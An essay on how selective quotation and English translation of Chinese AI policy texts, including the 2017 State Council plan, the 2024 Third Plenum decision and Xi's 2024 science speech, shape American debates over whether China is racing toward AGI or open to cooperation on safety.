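In its 2017 plan, the State Council wanted to ensure that "the technological commanding heights are occupied, and applications are secure and controllable", in DigiChina's translation. Someone who believes China is racing can quote the first half, and someone who hopes for cooperation on safety can quote the second. Neither would mistranslate anything, but their readers would get very different ideas of the plan.

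### The 2017 plan in two lists

The plan has many other passages that suit one side or the other. These are the main ones, in the order they appear.

| Part of the plan | For the race narrative | For the safety-cooperation case |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic situation | China must seize the initiative in international competition, protect national security and lead new trends in AI | AI may disrupt employment, law, privacy and international norms, so China must minimize the risks |
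| Basic principles | First-mover advantage; concentrating forces on major undertakings; sharing research between military and civilian users | Taking part in the global management of AI |
| Goals for 2020 | An AI industry in the international first rank | First ethical norms and regulations in some areas |
| Goals for 2025 | Some technologies at a world-leading level; AI widely used in defense and other fields | First AI laws; the ability to assess and control AI security |
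| Goals for 2030 | A world-leading level; the commanding heights of AI technology | More complete laws and ethical norms |
| Tasks | Recruiting top foreign scientists; AI for military command, war-gaming and equipment | Tools for testing the security of algorithms |
| Resources | Help for Chinese AI companies that buy foreign firms | Joint research centers and international AI organizations |
| Guarantee measures | Chinese companies leading the work on international standards | Supervision from design to use; plans for emergencies; cooperation on AI law |

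The passages in the right-hand column look stronger in the table than in the plan. Most of the detail on safety is in the fifth chapter, where the State Council said its purpose was the "healthy and rapid development" of AI. It wanted safety rules for self-driving cars and service robots partly so that companies could start using these machines sooner. But the passages are government commitments, and three are among the plan's goals with target dates.

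Eric Schmidt's 2017 summary of the State Council's AI plan drew on the goals it set for three dates, and said China would "dominate the industries of AI" by 2030. The plan's last item under each date is about norms, laws or regulations, which Schmidt left out. Anyone who knew the plan only from him would not have learned that China meant to regulate AI on the same timetable.

Although Transformer's long 2026 article *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* criticizes the race narrative, it doesn't quote the items Schmidt omitted. It mentions the 2017 plan only for its goal of becoming "a world leader in AI by 2030". As evidence that China is not racing to build AGI, it cites the "AI+" policy, which doesn't mention AGI, and the cautious verb "explore" in the plan for 2026 to 2030. The article draws on research by its author and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge professor who is probably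 the best-known academic critic of the race narrative. *An AI race for strategic advantage* (Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2018) had used China's ambitions in much the same way, describing China as announcing "ambitious goals for global leadership in AI".

Both sides used the 2017 plan's headline goal but not its safety passages. The English translation may be part of the reason. DigiChina used "security" throughout the section on supervising AI, so a safety researcher who searches the translation for "safety" will miss the longest passage on the subject. The search will find a section on public safety, but that section is about using AI for biometric identification and police equipment.

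In the plan's chapter on guarantee measures, the State Council also called for research on major problems that all countries share, "such as robot alienation and safety supervision", and for deeper cooperation on AI laws and international rules. "Robot alienation" translates 机器人异化. *Yihua* (异化) is the Marxist term for alienation, but it can also describe something that changes into an alien or hostile form. The drafters didn't explain what they meant. If they meant robots that turn against people, this is the closest the plan comes to the "loss of control" that Xi spoke of nine years later, but few English readers would guess that from the translation.

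### Williams and the Third Plenum

The two sides chose different passages from the Third Plenum's decision of July 2024. Brandon Kirk Williams was then a senior fellow at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons. In *Winning the Defining Contest*, an article for The Washington Quarterly, Williams (2025) presents the meeting as part of an agenda "around dominating" what Xi calls 新质生产力, roughly new productive forces based on advanced technology. The verb "dominating" is Williams's own. From the decision he quotes "high-quality development" and "new industries, new business models, and new growth drivers", and he describes its plans for venture capital and state funds.

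Williams does not mention the clause on an AI safety supervision system, the one reform out of 300 that safety writers cite. He does quote the official study guide, which calls AI a "strategic technology" in a period of "explosive growth", and he adds that its compilers noted risks that require safety regulation. This suggests that he was quoting the answer to Question 97, which explains why China must establish the safety system. If so, he took his evidence of China's ambition from an official argument for regulating AI. Readers can't easily check this because his note lists a Chinese think tank's article and an American workshop summary instead of the guide.

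His other notes show a similar pattern. He cites *The Economist*'s "Is Xi Jinping an AI doomer?" at the end of a paragraph on China's economic troubles and Xi's reconciliation with technology executives, but does not mention Xi's possible fears of AI there. From DigiChina's 2025 forum he takes Paul Triolo's view that Chinese leaders are committed to AI supremacy, but not the more cautious views of other contributors. Triolo did not advocate racing. His *A Costly Illusion of Control*, published that year in The Cairo Review, criticizes the American effort to reach AGI first while slowing China down. Williams also refers to the PLA's "doctrine" of intelligentized warfare, although his notes include the CNA survey that found no official understanding of the term.

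Williams is much more balanced about China's abilities. He describes falling local revenues, a chip factory in Wuhan that never produced a chip, and Chinese military writers' doubts about their own position. He is writing about economic competition, which doesn't require discussing every clause of a fifty-page decision.

The missing clause does matter, however, to Williams's recommendation that the United States adopt AI "without undue regulation that exaggerates AI's risks" so that it can stay ahead of China. An American legislator weighing that advice would want to know that China's leaders called for a system of AI safety regulation at the meeting Williams describes. Safety writers omit something equally relevant if they cite the clause as a sign of restraint without mentioning that the same decision lists AI among eight strategic industries to promote.

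### "The main battlefield"

On his first page, Williams calls the "US-China struggle for AI and innovation leadership" the defining contest of the century. He writes that Xi "has framed this struggle" as the "front line and main battlefield of international competition". The quotation comes from CSET's translation of Xi (2024), *Speech at the Nationwide S&T Conference*, which Xi gave to scientists on June 24, 2024. The Party journal *Qiushi* later published an official English version, Xi (2025), *Striving to Build a Country Strong in Science and Technology*. Xi used *zhuzhanchang* (主战场), "main battlefield", twice in the speech.

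| Chinese | CSET | Official English |
|---|---|---|
| 高技术领域成为国际竞争最前沿和主战场 | high-tech is the "front line and main battlefield" | high-tech is the "forefront and main arena" |
| 面向经济主战场 | "oriented toward the main battleground, namely the economy" | targeting "national economic development" |

In the Chinese text and both translations, Xi is talking about the high-tech field (高技术领域). He did not name the United States there, and AI appears in the speech in lists with chips, quantum technology and biotechnology. Williams replaced Xi's topic with his own. Later in the article, he writes that Xi told scientists to "battle" on this front with a "new sense of urgency". In CSET's translation, Xi wants to "further enhance our sense of urgency" and doesn't tell anyone to battle.

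The military image is also weaker in Chinese than in English. The second phrase in the table is a stock slogan used to urge scientists to do research that helps the economy. Tracking People's Daily's *Breakdown of Xi's Speech on China's Quest for Science & Technology Strength* translates it as "the main economic battlefield", which nobody would take for a threat. *Qianyan* (前沿) can mean a military front line, but CSET translates it as "cutting edge" elsewhere in the speech. The official translators removed the battlefield imagery from both phrases, which makes them milder than the Chinese.

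Williams was still right about Xi's general outlook. Just before the disputed phrase, Xi said that the technological revolution was intertwined with great-power rivalry, surely with the United States in mind. Just after it, he called on China to seize the commanding heights. An advocate of cooperation could mislead readers just as easily by quoting Xi's later line that "openness and cooperation are the only right way forward".

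### How passages get chosen

Institutions make most of the choices about what to translate before an American analyst starts to write. Translation takes time and money, so they translate what they expect their readers to use. CSET serves people who make technology and security policy, so it translates industrial plans and leaders' speeches on science. Concordia AI's newsletter serves people worried about dangerous AI, so it searched China's latest five-year plan for passages on safety. Both do useful work, but someone who reads only one of them will get a partial view of Chinese policy even if every translation is perfect.

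The source of funding is a poor guide to which side will benefit. According to Transformer, the foundation Open Philanthropy, which is concerned about global catastrophes, funded both CSET and RAND. Now called Coefficient Giving, it is also Transformer's main funder. It has therefore supported both the institution whose translation Williams quotes and a publication that attacks the race narrative.

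A short excerpt or paraphrase of a translation usually reaches more readers than the full text. South China Morning Post's *Here's why China may regret the Pyrrhic victory* describes the 2017 plan as a national program "to overtake the United States" in AI by 2030. DigiChina's full translation of the plan does not mention the United States.

The citations then make it hard to see how little Chinese text a claim rests on. All 32 of Williams's notes cite works in English, though several are translations. Opponents of racing also rely on English sources. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, write that China is not obviously talking or behaving, at least in public, as if it were trying to beat the United States to superintelligence. They cite a newsletter, an article in *Nature*, a university blog and Triolo's essay in support,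 and an NBC News report that points the other way, but no Chinese document. Some of these sources draw on people who read Chinese, so the statement may well be right, but the five references are not five independent examinations of the evidence.

Machine translation is less reliable on single sentences, because Chinese writers often omit the subject when the reader can infer it from the previous sentence. In the 2017 plan, DigiChina's translators had to supply "[China]" in several places, and they used square brackets to mark the addition. A translation program given only one sentence fills in the subject without that context, and its fluent English doesn't mark what was added. The output also doesn't show whether the sentence came from a State Council plan or an anonymous commentary.

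Chinese readers also select from American documents. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America was in Shanghai in July 2025 when the United States released its AI Action Plan, which opens by declaring a race for "global dominance in AI". Transformer reports that a Chinese participant at a meeting there said the plan made things very hard for people in China arguing for safety guardrails.

### Is the race a fiction?

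Researchers were studying the language of an AI race within a year or so of the 2017 plan. Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh distinguished the dangers of an actual race from those of talking about one. They thought either could make conflict more likely or encourage developers to neglect safety. They also thought the talk reflected real changes in company and government strategy.

By 2025 Ó hÉigeartaigh was much more skeptical. In "The Most Dangerous Fiction", he examined the claim that China is racing the United States to superintelligence to gain lasting dominance. Rendall and colleagues quote his conclusion that this story "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". He made a similar case to a wider audience in *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are*, an essay about how China's strategy puts long-term development first. *The three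 main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes the passage "A race needs at least two competitors trying to win." On this view, the race to AGI is mostly among American companies.

The argument is partly about China, where officials mostly describe AI as a general-purpose technology like electricity, and partly about who gains from the story in the United States. Transformer gives many American examples. Mark Zuckerberg told senators in 2018 that restrictions on technologies such as facial recognition would let Chinese competitors get ahead. Opponents of a California safety bill said in 2024 that it would "let China take the lead on AI". In its advice on the Trump administration's AI plan, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times and invoked it in every proposal.

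One striking example involves no translation. According to *The New Yorker*, Sam Altman of OpenAI warned American intelligence officials in 2017 of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said his company would need billions of dollars in public money to compete. One official later concluded that Altman's warning was a sales pitch.

Ó hÉigeartaigh calls the fiction dangerous because it could come true. If Chinese leaders see the United States racing for a permanent advantage, they may decide they have to race too. Rendall and colleagues share this fear. They argue that a race could lead to war or to humans losing control of AI, and that the United States might lose the race anyway. The idea has reached other universities and policy groups. In June 2026, Cambridge's Bennett School of Public Policy published *Reimagining the AI Arms Race*, a collection of essays that question the metaphor.

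The best reply is that people's motives for telling a story don't show that it is false. A company that wants a subsidy may exaggerate a threat, but it may also be describing a real one. The case for racing also doesn't have to depend on what China intends. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) reports that Altman and Anthropic's Dario Amodei both think a more democratic world depends on democracies developing AGI before authoritarian states do. That argument would still apply if China were moving toward AGI slowly, for economic reasons, without trying to beat anyone. China could also change its mind quickly, and by then it might be too late for the United States to respond.

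This reply is serious, but it defends staying ahead of China only as a precaution, which is a weaker position than the claim that China is already racing, since that claim implies the United States has no choice. Someone who argues from precaution has to weigh the chance that racing will provoke China and explain why staying ahead is worth the added risk to safety. Ó hÉigeartaigh's word "fiction" fits the claim about superintelligence and lasting dominance much better than it fits ordinary competition over AI, which Chinese leaders describe openly.

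### What analysts can reasonably leave out

Analysts have to leave out most of a long Chinese document, and quoting only the relevant parts is normal practice. A fair test is whether an omitted passage would change the conclusion. For example, the 2017 plan's goals for AI laws would affect a claim that Beijing cares only about speed, while its pages on smart fisheries wouldn't affect an argument about military AI.

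Analysts can also say that they don't rely on official phrases, because capability and conduct are evidence by themselves. Williams points to a $138 billion state-backed technology fund, a third, $47.5 billion round of investment in chips, and more than $26 billion spent in 2024 on older chipmaking machines. However *zhuyao* is translated, these figures show that China is determined to reduce its dependence on foreign technology, though the chips have many uses besides AI.

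But analysts also have to choose which conduct to cite. Transformer's article notes that the Chinese government has made no concerted move to centralize computing power, which a state program to build AGI would need. It also compares the roughly $2 billion that the Chinese company Zhipu had raised with the $13 billion that Microsoft alone had invested in OpenAI. Those facts are as relevant as Williams's, and they suggest a country that is spending heavily on technology but not betting on AGI. Rendall and colleagues also judge the United States by its conduct, pointing out that Washington has repeatedly loosened its controls on advanced chips, which is odd for a government that believes it is in a race for survival.

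### Better habits for translators and readers

CSET's version of Xi's 2024 speech is a good model for translators. The text is complete, and the first page has CSET's usual link to the Chinese, the names of the translator and editor, and a note that Xinhua is a state-run press agency. The translators print Chinese terms in parentheses and explain difficult choices. For example, they explain in a note that they translated 强国 (*qiangguo*, literally "strong nation") as "world power" when Xi seemed to mean power in general and as "powerhouse" when he meant strength in one field, such as science.

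Williams still changed the subject of Xi's sentence. CSET did not print the Chinese for "front line and main battlefield", perhaps because the words are easy to translate. Translators could give the Chinese for phrases people are likely to quote, as well as for technical terms, and mention when a phrase is a cliché. For example, a short note that "main battlefield" also appears in a slogan about the economy would have helped.

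People who quote translations can keep the original's grammatical subject, say who issued the document and where in it the passage appears, and mention the strongest passage on the other side. Williams, for example, could have written that Xi called high technology the main battlefield of international competition, which would have been accurate and nearly as useful to his argument.

Including the original Chinese terms in a translation also helps readers who don't know Chinese. DigiChina's translation of the 2017 plan includes none. If it gave 安全 (*anquan*) after "security" in the heading on AI supervision, a safety researcher could search the Chinese text for those characters and find the passages that a search for "safety" in the English misses.
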